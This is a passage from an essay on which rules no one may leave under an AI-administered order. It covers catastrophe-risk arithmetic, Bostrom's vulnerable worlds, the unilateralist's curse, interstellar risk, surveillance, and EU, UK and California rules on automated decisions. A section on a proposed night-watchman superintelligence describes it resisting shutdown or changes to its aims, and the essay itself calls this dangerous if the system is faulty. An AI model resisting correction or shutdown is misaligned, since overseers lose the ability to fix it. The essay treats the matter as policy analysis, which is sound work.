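Fewer people than that can refuse the vaccine, because it does not work on everybody. According to *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, a vaccine that is 95% effective has to reach about 88% of people if R0 is 6, and more than 99% if R0 is 19. By the same arithmetic, about 3.5% can opt out if R0 is 12, but only 0.6% if it is 18. Nobody can opt out if R0 is 20 or more. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target for Current Vaccination* puts the immune share needed at an R0 of 20 at 95%, which such a vaccine achieves only if everyone takes it.

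The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. If everyone who refuses the vaccine moves to the same valley, measles can spread there even though the country as a whole is above the threshold. A group that leaves together forms such a cluster and should expect outbreaks. But if nearly everyone around it is immune, the outbreaks mostly hurt its own members, as the usual argument for exit assumes.

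When one party can cause a harm alone, no number of exemptions is safe. If an administrator copied the measles figures and exempted 5% of the world's people from a ban on engineering pathogens, 400 million people would be exempt, and one of them could be enough to cause the harm. Even the first exemption carries the full risk *p* if it is unguarded, meaning that nobody removes the dangerous equipment or monitors how the group uses it.

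### Adding up many departures

If each party has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, it gets through the year without one with probability 1 − *p*. For *N* parties over *T* years, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

This is the calculation behind Yudkowsky's deck of cards, with time added. The laboratory community above, with its *p* of one in 100,000, has about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a century. If 1,000 such communities leave, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in that time is about 63%.

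| Independent parties | *p* = 1 in 100,000 a year | *p* = 1 in 1 million | *p* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

*Chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years.*

A designer can also start from the total risk that people are willing to accept. To hold *P* to 1% over the century with 1,000 parties, *p* has to be about one in 10 million. This is one way to find the threshold that Nozick could not derive from natural rights, but somebody still has to choose the total. Even 1% is not obviously low enough, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

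A record of good behaviour could never show that a group meets this standard. Even if 1,000 communities went a century without a catastrophe, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* was below about three in 100,000, which is 300 times higher than the standard allows. Other evidence is needed, most plausibly that the group lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe or that somebody would stop it in time.

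The 63% figure depends on the parties' risks being independent. If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that either all the parties caused a catastrophe or none did, 1,000 parties would be no more dangerous than one. Uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a weapon is physically impossible, and a 10% chance that it is possible and that each party has a one in 10,000 chance of using it each year. The average *p* is still one in 100,000, but *P* is now about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the weapon can't be built at all.

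Departures can also make each other more dangerous. If one state leaves and starts a weapons programme, its neighbour may leave and start its own out of fear. In that case *p* rises with *N*, and the formula gives an answer that is too low.

The value of *p* is also unlikely to stay constant. If it fell by the same percentage each year and halved every ten years, *P* for the 1,000 communities would be about 14% after a century and would hardly rise after that. If it doubled every ten years instead, perhaps because equipment kept getting cheaper, *P* would pass 50% in about 26 years, compared with 69 years for a constant *p*.

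The calculation also leaves out any defence not already counted in the estimate of *p*. An additional defence that stopped 99 catastrophes in 100 would lower the figure for 1,000 communities from 63% to 1%. This would have the same effect as making each community a hundred times safer, without requiring the communities' cooperation.

### Bostrom's vulnerable worlds

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over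 a decade.

An order under a capable AI administrator would be one way out of this condition, and an unguarded exit would return the departing party to it. How much that matters depends on which of Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability is present.

In a Type-1 world, mass destruction is too easy to cause. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Counting a departing city as one party would be a mistake in such a world. If each of its million residents could build the bomb, *N* is closer to a million, however peaceful the city's government is.

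A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", gives powerful actors a reason to use destructive weapons they already have. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have suffered relatively little damage, so each side would have had to fear the other. A departing state might attack out of the same fear, without wanting to conquer anybody. An administrator could make the departure safer by protecting both the state and its neighbours. It would also owe this protection to a state that it had forbidden to arm.

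In a Type-2b world, such as one with "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom supposes that the climate had turned out several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and that the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. As with vaccination, a community of 5,000 could leave the emissions rules without making a noticeable difference. An administrator could let groups leave until their combined emissions approached a limit, but nearly everyone would want to be exempt.

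A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that everyone believes is worth using. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into strange matter, a hypothetical form that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself. Bostrom accepts that analysis gives such accidents a negligible chance, but the analysis could contain a mistake like the one at the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Restricting exit offers little protection here, because the administrator might run the experiment itself.

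Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive and says he has not seen a data series showing such a trend. He also worries that reasoning from extreme and unlikely cases leads to bad policy. That worry is a good reason not to treat every departing group as a potential bomb-maker, but it is a less persuasive argument against restricting a group whose equipment an inspector has examined and found dangerous.

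### Mistakes by well-meaning parties

A well-meaning, careful group can still cause a catastrophe if it is wrong about what would help. Suppose ten departed communities could each release a gene drive, a genetic alteration that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, to wipe out a disease-carrying insect. Suppose also that the release would do more harm than good. Each community studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 5% chance of reaching the wrong answer. The chance that at least one releases the gene drive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one equally reliable body decided for all of them, the chance would be 5%.

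Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each party's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is positive. The errors are unbiased, but the most optimistic party decides for everybody. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each party has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake, and with four parties the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth.

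The curse is worse when nobody can undo the act. It may also be worse among departed groups than the model implies. People who thought a project was a bad idea probably never built the equipment for it, so those who could go ahead are mostly optimists about it.

Parties can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, by acting only when an initiative's benefits seem to far outweigh its harms, or by accepting a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until the Asilomar conference the following year, where they agreed on guidelines. Groups that have left a common order may find this harder, particularly if they left to avoid deferring to anybody. An exit agreement could require them to consult others before an irreversible act, which would restrict them much less than continuing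 to obey all the rules.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral acts have often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They also point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block an initiative. If ten states each had a veto over departures, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, about 40% of harmless departures would be blocked.

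### Departures to other stars

On Earth the number of departing parties has some limit, but Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, considers a case without one. Settlers who reach one star system can send settlers to others, until there are perhaps hundreds of millions of settled systems, too far apart for any central government to supervise. Spreading out protects them against asteroids and nuclear war but not against a harm that spreads by itself across a galaxy, and it increases the number of parties that could start one.

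Stone lists ten candidate disasters, including self-replicating probes built to destroy civilisations and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay would happen if empty space is not in its most stable state and something tips it into a more stable one, creating a destructive bubble that expands at the speed of light. Stone concludes that, with so many independent systems and so much time, the probability that somebody will trigger one of these disasters is effectively 100%. Stone therefore argues that settlement should wait for a governance system that can prevent them.

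The conclusion follows if at least one such disaster is possible, cannot be stopped, and has a probability per system that does not fall towards zero. As *NT* grows without limit, no constant *p* is small enough to avoid disaster. Stone is less sure of the premises, and has since given estimates that vary from day to day, between 20% and 70%, for the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation.

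The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the argument, pointed out that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems goes through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total risk to 1% a century, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion. Ord does not think that a larger population within a system has the same effect, because a well-governed system need not be as dangerous as its most irresponsible citizen.

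Ord also gave a simple model in which some departures make everyone safer. In it, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet, and survivors can resettle the planets that fail. One planet alone faces a 10% risk of losing everything, and two face about 1%. The risk is lowest at about six planets, after which each new one adds more danger than protection. At a million planets, the risk reaches 63%. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model shows that the safest number of departures is not always zero.

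Some critics reply that defence will beat attack. To destroy something many light years away, an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small target, which the defender can keep moving unpredictably during the years a laser beam takes to arrive. Stone answers that a self-replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself to defeat it. Neither side has much evidence, but the critics' argument seems to justify a lower estimate of the risk from weapons that need aiming, though not of the risk from vacuum decay, which doesn't need to be aimed.

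It is unclear how much weight to give vacuum decay. *Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of 20 physics experts, whose average credence that our vacuum is only metastable, and so could decay, was 46%, but their answers fell into three groups of similar size, at 0–10%, 50% and 70–95%. Those who thought decay possible generally expected that triggering it would be very difficult even with a galaxy's resources. *Destroying the universe* considers triggering it very unlikely with the solar system's resources, but argues that if anyone could ever do so, a fully laissez-faire approach to settling space would be unwise. Vacuum decay can probably be ignored for now when considering an exit right on Earth.

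Another reply is that advanced civilisations will converge on the same moral views, and will at least agree not to destroy everything. Stone regards this as one of the best reasons to be less worried. Convergence would make deliberate destruction less likely, but groups that share all their values can still have accidents and suffer from the unilateralist's curse. Stone also thinks the most likely motive for triggering such a disaster is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Civilisations that agreed about morality might agree that this was justified. Convergence is also unlikely when people leave an order because they reject its values.

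Distance would eventually protect settlers from disasters elsewhere, because the expansion of the universe would cut them off from one another, but only after something like 20 billion years. In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one commenter suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all. Another pointed out that velocities do not add this way. Two probes that each leave at 70% of the speed of light move apart at about 94% of it, and a signal from one can still reach the other.

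Distance protects better against harms that need contact to spread. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that a computer virus or a misaligned AI can spread only to worlds that stay in contact, and that some groups would settle new planets to get away from everyone else. These groups could preserve humanity if the rest of it failed. An administrator might therefore have a reason to let a few of them go, provided they could not start a disaster that spreads without contact.

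Another objection in the discussion of Stone's post is that superintelligent AI will govern the physical world before anyone settles another star, so settlers could never carry out such an act. Stone replies that a mission might leave first, although a faster ship could probably catch up with it. If the objection is right, letting the settlers leave is safe only because they would still be subject to some rules.

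## Choosing the rules that no one may leave

Those settlers would still have to follow the common core, the rules that apply to everyone, including people who have left everything else. The more the core covers, the less an exit right is worth. People can leave nearly everything if the core contains only a ban on engineering plagues, but much less if it includes the tax code.

Consent, even the tacit kind that governments often cite to defend their laws, cannot justify the core rules, because those rules bind people who have openly withdrawn it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls power that does not rest on the consent of the person facing it "fundamental coercive power". He argues that any legitimacy it has comes from the moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. A core rule therefore needs a justification that holds even for someone who never agreed to anything, and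 the most obvious one is preventing catastrophic harm to outsiders.

### Agreeing before anyone wants to leave

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, uses a distinction that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock drew in 1962 between choosing rules and making choices within them. People who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on the rules for later decisions, because they do not know what position they will be in when those decisions are made. A monastery and a biotechnology company would not agree on how to live, but both might accept a ban on engineered plagues, since either could be a victim. Agreement gets harder once the company has designed a laboratory that the ban would close, so it is better to settle the core rules, which no one may leave, before anyone applies to leave.

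The same agenda borrows three levels of rules from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Some rules govern day-to-day action, collective-choice rules govern how people may change those, and constitutional rules govern collective choice itself. How hard each level should be to amend is a separate design decision. A ban on making pandemic pathogens belongs at the top level, where rules are hardest to change, while the list of banned pathogens belongs lower down because biologists keep learning which ones are dangerous.

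An administrator that could add at will to the list of rules that no one may leave might extend a ban on plagues to cover brewing. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that rules AI agents adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. People who have left need published, stable rules the most, because they probably have no say in drafting them.

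### Three designs

Nozick closes *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by proposing a very small core of rules that no one may leave. He asks his readers to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner and Gandhi, among others, living in the same utopia, and does not believe that one society could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which anyone may found any kind of community, and people can try communities and leave those they dislike. A community can be much stricter than the framework. For example, a commune may require equal sharing and refuse to exempt a member who wants to stay.

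The framework's central authority would stop communities from invading each other and seizing people or property. It would also settle conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully and enforce each person's right to leave. It could not make one community support another. Nozick wants the framework to always stay voluntary but leaves most of its other details open.

This core covers communities that attack each other but has no rule for laboratory leaks. That rule would have to come from Nozick's earlier chapter on risk. Nozick also rejects compulsory waiting periods for people founding a community, but only those meant to protect the founders from their own bad decisions. A waiting period meant to protect the neighbours would need a separate argument.

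In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a much larger core in a scenario called "benevolent dictator". A superintelligence rules the Earth and divides it into sectors for different tastes, such as learning, religion, gaming or living off the land. The rules that apply in every sector include bans on harming other people, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence. Most sectors add local rules, although the Libertarian Sector has none. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. In Tegmark's example, two women become lovers in a sector where homosexuality carries a prison sentence. They can go to prison or leave for ever, and if they leave, they will not see their old friends again unless those friends leave too.

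In a scenario Tegmark offers as a possibility to consider, people can choose their local rules but cannot leave the AI's rule, because it governs every sector. Everyone wears a bracelet that can monitor, sedate or execute them. The ban on harming others applies to both bar fights and plagues, and the AI also limits how many children people have. Tegmark describes several groups who resent this arrangement.

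*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a narrower core than Tegmark's in one respect, because it leaves murders and other small-scale crimes to national governments. In other respects, its core goes well beyond Nozick's. But it omits the rule that matters most to Nozick, since none of the night watchman's duties guarantees anyone the right to leave a country.

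### The night watchman's duties

The night watchman's central duty is to stop invasions. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anybody. Invasions kill outsiders, so a state that has left every other rule should remain under this one. But a seceded region's protection depends on whether the night watchman recognises the secession. If it does not, it may regard soldiers who arrive to retake the region as police. The proposal also accepts that a major power might demand an exception, such as for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Governments could easily bargain away the safety of seceding regions in the same way.

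Preventing large-scale bioterror is the easiest duty to justify, because a single release of a pathogen could kill people on every continent. Under the proposal, the night watchman would also prevent genocide. Hardly anyone would object, but a genocide often kills people inside the state that commits it, so preventing harm to outsiders cannot be the only reason for this duty.

To prevent rival superintelligences, the night watchman would block training runs that might produce them, or audit the resulting systems to check that they would not do anything it is meant to prevent. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow other AIs to become more capable. A hostile superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and even a peaceful one might leave the night watchman unable to stop someone else from doing so. The scope of this duty depends on the night watchman's other duties. If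 it also polices negotiations, an AI could fail its audit just because it would help a government bargain unfairly.

Its duty to protect its own integrity depends on the others in the same way. The night watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. This seems reasonable while the night watchman works properly, because a guard that any terrorist could switch off would be useless, but it becomes dangerous if the night watchman is faulty. A core that includes this duty should also make clear that refusing to be governed is not an attack on the administrator.

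The duty to delay claims to space has a different basis. In the proposal's example, England in 1700 gave other powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving up. For the same reasons, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to colonise it, the night watchman would stop the probes.

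This is an argument about fairness. Losing a share of distant galaxies is not a catastrophe like a plague. People can also ignore a claim on paper. One commenter points out that Spain and Portugal often renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between them, and that the rest of the world largely disregarded it. Probes are harder to undo than treaties, and if they could also carry dangerous technology out of reach, as Stone fears, that would be a reason to stop them regardless of their owners' claims.

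Lock-in means an arrangement that nobody can later change. The proposal's main example is authoritarian rule that AI enforces permanently. A worldwide regime of this kind would be about as bad and as irreversible as anything the core is meant to prevent, but one confined to a single country that had left would mostly harm people inside it. A broad duty to prevent lock-in might also forbid a religious community from adopting a constitution that its members could never amend, even if all of them were free to leave. Guaranteeing that they can leave would deal with most of the problem and interfere much less. A permanent night watchman would itself be a form of lock-in, which is partly why the proposal would let the major powers retire it by consensus.

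The last duty, preventing underhanded negotiation tactics, goes furthest beyond preventing catastrophic harm. The proposal's example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. That would be ugly, but it would not kill many people. Releasing a virus would, but the duty to prevent bioterror already covers threats to do that. Most negotiation uses some leverage, so a departing state that threatened to stop trading with its neighbours unless they accepted its exit might be breaking this rule. One commenter calls additions like these "poison-pill" ideas that would make the whole scheme unacceptable to the major powers, which is a practical reason, besides the moral one, to keep the core short.

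### The surveillance a small core needs

A core with few rules may still need a lot of surveillance. Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that enforces only the rule that nobody may create another superintelligence. It uses the least intrusive technology it can, but it still monitors every attempt to create one. It may spread ideas that discourage such research, distract the researchers or, if necessary, erase their memories of their progress. How much an administrator has to watch depends less on the number of rules than on how easily people can hide a violation, and a small laboratory is easier to hide than an army.

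Bostrom argues that a hidden threat requires preventive policing, which means stopping individuals and small groups, with extremely high reliability, from committing highly illegal acts. Punishment is not enough, because it would not deter the apocalyptic residual. In the most intensive version he describes, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP.

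Every community would have to take part in the monitoring. Bostrom argues that if one person could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed itself well otherwise. Many communities would want to leave to protect their members' privacy.

Even accurate software would mostly raise false alarms. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. Among eight billion people, it would flag eight million innocent people and at most 8,000 dangerous ones. In a departed community of 5,000, it would flag about five people a year, almost certainly all innocent. Such alarms might justify a question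 or a visit, but not an arrest. However, Bostrom expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after bombs had ruined a few great cities.

Bostrom has serious reservations about such surveillance and gives no overall verdict. He warns that it could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that people who knew they were always being recorded might become bland and guarded. A system kept on standby would still carry some of these risks, because a later government could switch it on. But a sudden discovery might leave only a few days to respond, which is too little time to build a system from scratch.

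He also says his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. That would cover engineered plagues, but probably not hard bargaining or early claims to galaxies.

As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve before the system can operate, and showing each of them only what it needs. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal suggests that AI inspectors could search for one kind of weapon, report what they found and then lose all memory of everything else, which human inspectors cannot do. Someone else replies that people have little reason to believe the searches are so limited, and that governments would be tempted to extend them. The suggestion still seems worth pursuing, provided the departing party can examine the inspector before letting it in.

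The party should also know who controls the inspector. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that companies could direct AI agents to enforce or ignore laws to suit their business, and that authoritarian governments could use the agents to stifle dissent. If people lost control of the agents altogether, the agents might enforce the law in ways nobody had predicted.

### Four tests for a core rule

A rule should have to pass four tests to enter the core:

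1. Breaking it could seriously harm very many people outside the departing party.
2. Nobody could undo that harm or compensate for it afterwards.
3. No milder measure would prevent the harm well enough.
4. Inspectors can check compliance without watching everything else the party does.

Whoever wants to add a rule that no one may leave should have to prove it is necessary, since an administrator can always think of another useful one. Leaving out a necessary rule could be fatal, while a single unnecessary one may be merely annoying, but unnecessary rules add up and eventually make the exit right worthless.

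| Rule | Harm to very many outsiders | Irreversible | Milder measures | Verifiable | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on synthesising pandemic pathogens | Yes | Yes | Help, but not enough | Partly | Yes |
| Limit on training compute | If the AI could overpower others | Probably | Audits, once reliable | Yes, for large sites | Yes, temporarily |
| Ban on cruelty to digital minds | No | Often | Few | Poorly | Not by these tests |
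| General tax | No | No | Fees | Yes | No |

The pathogen ban is the strongest candidate, although it does not pass the last test easily. Bostrom recommends tracking key materials, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories and requiring biotechnology suppliers to know their customers. These measures would supplement the ban by letting inspectors concentrate on a few suppliers and laboratories instead of everyone's homes. The ban should cover only listed pathogens, not biology in general, and should lapse for each pathogen once outsiders can reliably protect themselves against it. It should also bind the administrator's own laboratories, because a leak from one of them would be just as deadly.

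Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Limiting it is a crude way to prevent a rival superintelligence, but a site with enough chips and electricity for a very large training run would be hard to hide. The limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after ten years a training run within the limit could produce a system that would originally have needed about a thousand times as much compute. The administrator would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary computers, or test what finished systems can do.

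A permanent limit would also have serious drawbacks. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's scenarios, describes the Gatekeeper's world as one with plenty of slightly subhuman robots, where technological progress is "forever stymied". A superintelligent administrator would presumably be above the limit, and would benefit from keeping everyone else below it. The rule should therefore expire unless somebody other than the administrator renews it.

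A general tax does not qualify as a rule that no one may leave, because a community that stops paying for other people's schools leaves them only slightly poorer, and money can make up the loss. A charge to fund the inspections is a harder case. A community that has left is still safer when inspectors prevent a plague elsewhere, and inspections could collapse if too many communities left without paying. But the collapse would be gradual, and the administrator could respond by charging for services the communities still used. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the outside world might also owe a harmless community more for restricting it than the community owed for the inspections.

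### People inside a departed community

Catastrophic harm is by definition harm to outsiders, so the four tests do not protect members whom a community harms. The usual reason for not intervening to protect members is that they chose the community and can leave it. That reason does not apply to children, prisoners or a conscious program on somebody's private computer.

Digital minds are the most extreme case. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, where property rights are the only sacred principle, a vindictive person could legally copy an enemy's uploaded mind and torture the copy in a virtual world, with pain more intense and longer-lasting than biology allows. Tegmark notes that Bostrom calls making a conscious AI suffer "mind crime". Software is easy to copy, so one community could hold more victims than there are people outside it, as in Yudkowsky's "hell polis". None of the victims would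 have agreed to leave the common order.

Nozick's later work offers some support for a ban on torture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to hold that every society may coercively demand an "ethics of respect", consisting of negative rights, and nothing more. Torture clearly violates such rights. If digital minds have rights at all, a community should not be able to escape the ban by leaving.

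There are also good arguments on the other side. Nobody can yet say with confidence which programs can suffer, so the administrator would impose its own answer on people who may have left because they disagreed with it. The limits of protection are also unclear. Many people in Tegmark's sectors are morally outraged by what happens in other sectors and want to impose their own code everywhere. If suffering inside a community were always enough to justify intervention, an administrator could regulate its farms, its schools and its religion. Enforcement would also be a problem, because almost any computer might contain a victim and inspectors would have to read private files to find out.

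It is probably best to admit a rule on a second, narrow ground, that it prevents very severe harm to someone who never agreed to the departure and cannot get away. This would cover genocide and the torture of minds that are very likely conscious, but not a harsh commune whose adult members could leave. Inspectors could look for large-scale cruelty at the big computing sites they already visit to enforce the compute limit. They would miss a single victim on a private machine, which is terrible to accept, but the alternative is to search every computer in every community.

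The narrow ground is defensible only if people who could leave are really able to do so. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book about communities beyond the nation-state, argues that nobody can give up the right to know about other communities, because the right to exit depends on it. A community may describe the outside world as unfavourably as it likes, but may not cut its members off from it. Tegmark's AI gives every child a basic education, which includes teaching them that they may move to another sector. Nozick also wants children to know their alternatives, but he expects resistance from parents, who may think it important that their children never hear about a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

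Communities may also have claims on people who want to leave. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* mentions members who received an education in return for a promise to use it at home, members with families to support, and members who have committed a crime. The first two are weak grounds for holding anyone, because a community can still pursue a claim for money after the person has moved abroad. A violent crime is a stronger ground, but breaking a law against leaving is not.

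*Farewell to Westphalia* holds that the right to exit takes priority over a community's integrity, and suggests that people should always have the resources to undo their past choices. A community that owns all property in common would find this expensive. Still, a member who owns nothing and has never seen the outside world can hardly use a right to leave. The core should at least guarantee a private way to contact outsiders and safe passage to the border. It would be better for an organization run by humans to provide both, since a community that left to get away from an AI would have good reason to object to the same AI talking to its children.

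## Giving individuals an opt-out they can use

Most people who live under AI-administered rules will never try to found their own community. They are more likely to want an opt-out that lets a human decide on their loan, benefits or job application. Having a clerk review a loan application endangers nobody outside the bank, so the reasons for restricting dangerous departures hardly apply, and designers can concentrate on whether the opt-out works.

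### Who can refuse a machine's decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as when a website refuses someone credit. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, calls Article 22 a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

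Security concerns alone do not override the right. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, mention that a legislature may authorise automated monitoring for fraud and tax evasion, but a company that cites fraud still needs one of the exceptions to the right.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Had the court agreed, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score was produced. An AI administrator overseen by human bodies could easily divide responsibility in the same way, with one system scoring people and an official signing whatever it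 recommends.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could make the same decision.

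The member states, which negotiate in the Council, have objected mainly to the first of these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition but adds a recital under which an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could also make it. Under that reading, it is hard to see how any online lender would fail the test.

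These changes are not yet law. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own and faced more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until the two agree on a final text, Article 22 applies in its original form.

The United Kingdom has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for handling personal data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Most people therefore cannot prevent an automated decision,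 but they can require a human to review it. The police may suspend these safeguards where applying them would, for example, obstruct an investigation or threaten national security, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

California's regulations on automated decision-making came into force in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare that a system makes without human involvement. Consumers, including employees and job applicants, may opt out in advance, but a business need not offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Some hiring, admissions and work-allocation systems are also exempt from the opt-out requirement. Businesses may withhold details that would help people get around their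 fraud defences.

Most Californian businesses will probably offer the appeal rather than an advance opt-out, because it is cheaper. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications and its system refuses a tenth of them. If half of the refused applicants appeal, staff have to read 5,000 files. If a fifth of all applicants opted out in advance, staff would have to read 20,000. An appeal is good enough for someone who only wants the loan, but the reviewer starts from the system's decision, and the appeal doesn't help someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all.

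These laws were not written for an administrator that guards against catastrophes, which would need a rule for what happens while a human decides. Suppose a laboratory orders synthetic DNA, and a machine that screens for pandemic pathogens rejects the order. The laboratory may have good reasons to want a biologist to review it. The supplier should hold the DNA until the biologist has decided, because otherwise anyone could get past the screening by objecting. If a machine cuts off someone's disability benefit, though, the payments should continue until a human has decided. In both cases the opt-out changes who applies the rule but exempts nobody from it.

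### Kukathas and Okin on the freedom to leave

Political theorists have argued for decades about what makes a right to leave real, mostly with religious and cultural minorities in mind.

Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), nearly treats the freedom to leave as sufficient. He pictures a good society as a group of islands, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. If a community's members acquiesce in its rules and may leave, outsiders should not force it to become more liberal, even if it treats some members badly. People disagree deeply about justice, and Kukathas does not trust any central power to settle the matter for everyone. He also argues that someone who would lose a great deal by leaving is still just as free to leave, though the loss may affect their decision.

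This argument has some merit. A company that doubles an employee's salary makes it much more expensive for her to resign, but nobody would call her a prisoner.

Susan Moller Okin answered the essays Kukathas had been writing since 1992 in a 2002 article about "realistic rights of exit". In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn from childhood that a good woman obeys. By adulthood, they may have no money, no qualifications and little idea of how anyone lives elsewhere. Okin concluded that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Even a woman who could leave may find it unthinkable, because she would lose her family and her religion along with the rules she objects to. Women who cannot credibly threaten to leave also have less influence within the group.

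Okin gives the better account of who actually leaves a community. But Kukathas's distrust of central power is more persuasive when that power is an AI administrator, which could inspect every household and reform every school. No twentieth-century ministry could do that. A designer has to help people leave their communities without giving the administrator a reason to run them.

Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) usefully sorts the losses people face when they leave a group by their source. Some are part of leaving itself, as when someone who quits a church loses its sacraments. Others come from other people's freedom, as when old friends stop calling. A liberal state can do nothing about either. But a group may also inflict losses it has no right to inflict, for example by getting a former member sacked, and the state can forbid these.

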